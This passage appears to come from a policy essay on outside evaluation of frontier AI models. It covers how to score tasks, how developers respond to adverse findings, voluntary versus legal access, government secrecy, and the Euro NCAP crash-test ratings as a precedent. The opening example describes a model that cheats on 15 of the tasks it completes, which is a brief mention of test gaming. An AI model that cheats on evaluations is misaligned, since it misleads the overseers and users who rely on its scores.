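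Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of those 60. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, 45% if the evaluator counts it as failure, and 53% (45 of 85) if the evaluator drops those 15 tasks. More access wouldn't determine which score to use. The evaluator has to decide what the test is for, preferably in advance, and publish all three scores if the choice changes the conclusion.

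Badly designed rules can waste access on a larger scale. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that an outside assessment scheme could miss the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law left employers to judge whether it applied to their software, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the other 373 were breaking it.

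A rule for AI developers could fail in the same way if it covered only models that a company itself judged dangerous. It could also fail if customers read a certificate for a narrow claim as a general guarantee. A regulator can reduce both risks by setting the threshold itself and requiring every certificate to name the model, version, tests and expiry date.

### Whether companies act on findings

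Even a sound test has little effect if the developer ignores the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies and governments had responded to outside findings. The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

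Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company publicly documented it and credited the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

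The study measures only visible responses, so it probably understates how often companies fix problems. A developer may repair a fault quietly because an announcement would help attackers or embarrass the company, or it may already have planned the repair. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The data can't show whether that happened, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

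The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. A simple version would be a public register of findings. A developer would have a fixed period to accept a finding, dispute it or explain why it can't comment yet, and the evaluator would then retest the model and record the result. Sensitive details could stay confidential, but the register would still show which findings were unanswered.

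### Voluntary access, purchasing rules and law

Voluntary access is quick to arrange and easy to adjust. OpenAI's pilots began within three months of Altman's promise, whereas a law would have taken much longer. But a developer can narrow a voluntary promise, as critics say OpenAI did, or withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Companies that refuse access face no penalty except bad publicity.

Purchasing rules give a developer a commercial reason to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. NIST's face recognition tests became important partly because public and private buyers asked for them. Purchasing rules have less influence on a company that doesn't need government customers, and they don't affect the internal use of a model that nobody is buying.

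A law can bind every developer above a threshold, including the least cooperative. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest towards requiring outside tests. The code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and breaking the Act can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early but can't find a qualified evaluator.

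The code calls for "appropriate" access and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, four times as long as the week some evaluators have had. It allows three standards of access (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes) but doesn't define them in technical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose that these mean black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information, though a developer could argue for a weaker interpretation.

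American state law has so far relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators were involved in carrying it out, but it doesn't require developers to involve them. Such a law shows when a developer refuses outside evaluation but doesn't give evaluators access to the model. New York's RAISE Act likewise focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

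Congress is considering several proposals. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately was leaked in October 2026. Under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

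A good law would give evaluators a minimum level of access and a right to publish, and would require developers to respond to adverse findings. It should leave the choice of tests to a body that can change them quickly, because a benchmark written into a statute would be out of date long before legislators could replace it.

### Government testing behind closed doors

A government can get access to AI models that no private evaluator could, yet tell the public very little. The United States has a voluntary framework for testing models under Executive Order 14409, but the government has refused to release documents about it, and a lawsuit is seeking the records. The argument for withholding them is security.

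That argument is strong for some material. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain instructions for making one, and a report on how to bypass a safeguard is dangerous until the developer has fixed the safeguard. Developers may also withdraw from a voluntary scheme if their trade secrets could end up in court records.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of the scheme. An attacker gains little from knowing which developers took part, how long testers had, what access they received, or who decides what happens after a bad result. Without this information, outsiders can't tell a demanding test from a formality. A company could also say that the government had tested its model, and no one could check what the test covered.

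The government has managed this balance before, when NIST kept its face photographs secret but published its method and every developer's error rates. The "selective disclosure" that Canada's institute favours would apply the same principle to dangerous subjects. When the two sides disagree about a document, an American judge can read it privately before deciding whether to release it.

### Crash tests and the power of a published rating

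Car safety offers a precedent for changing products by publishing test results, without legally requiring manufacturers to do well. Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, published its first results in February 1997. It grew out of work at Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, and its early backers included the British and Swedish governments and the international federation of motoring clubs. Its frontal test was harder than the one European law was about to require, at 64 kilometres an hour instead of 56. The programme rated cars with stars that any buyer could understand.

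Manufacturers attacked the programme, claiming that its standards were so strict that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but the Volvo S40 earned four stars five months later. The Rover 100, a small car with an old design, had received one star in the first round. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it before the end of the year. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, and manufacturers soon used good ratings in their advertisements.

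The ratings also seem to have reflected real differences in safety. Lie and Tingvall compared them with Swedish crash records in 2002 and found that cars with three or four stars had about 30% fewer severe and fatal injuries in collisions between cars than cars with two stars or no rating. Manufacturers were also improving their cars for other reasons, including the new legal tests, so Euro NCAP was only partly responsible for safer roads.

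Critics object that manufacturers design cars to pass the tests. The clearest evidence comes from a similar American programme run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 it ran the mirror image of the test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute began rating passenger-side protection the following year.

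Euro NCAP also keeps raising its standards, which stops manufacturers from relying on an old result. Fiat's Punto earned five stars in 2005 but none in 2017, when Euro NCAP retested what was still largely the same car. AI ratings would need to expire much sooner than car ratings.

The programme didn't need the manufacturers' permission to begin, because it could buy the cars. An AI equivalent could start with models sold to the public and publish results whether or not developers cooperated. Testers would need protection from terms of service that forbid some kinds of probing, which is one purpose of the legal safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Testing unreleased models would still require developers' consent or a law that compels access.

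Public ratings work best when the buyer bears the risk. Someone choosing a car wants to survive a crash, and a company choosing a model wants correct answers, but neither has as much reason to care about harm to strangers. Euro NCAP used to rate pedestrian safety separately, and most cars did poorly on it for years while their occupant ratings rose. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of the overall star rating, so a car could no longer earn five stars just by protecting the people inside it. An AI rating could similarly publish a separate score for each ability and deny the top grade to any model that poses a serious danger to people who never chose to use it.
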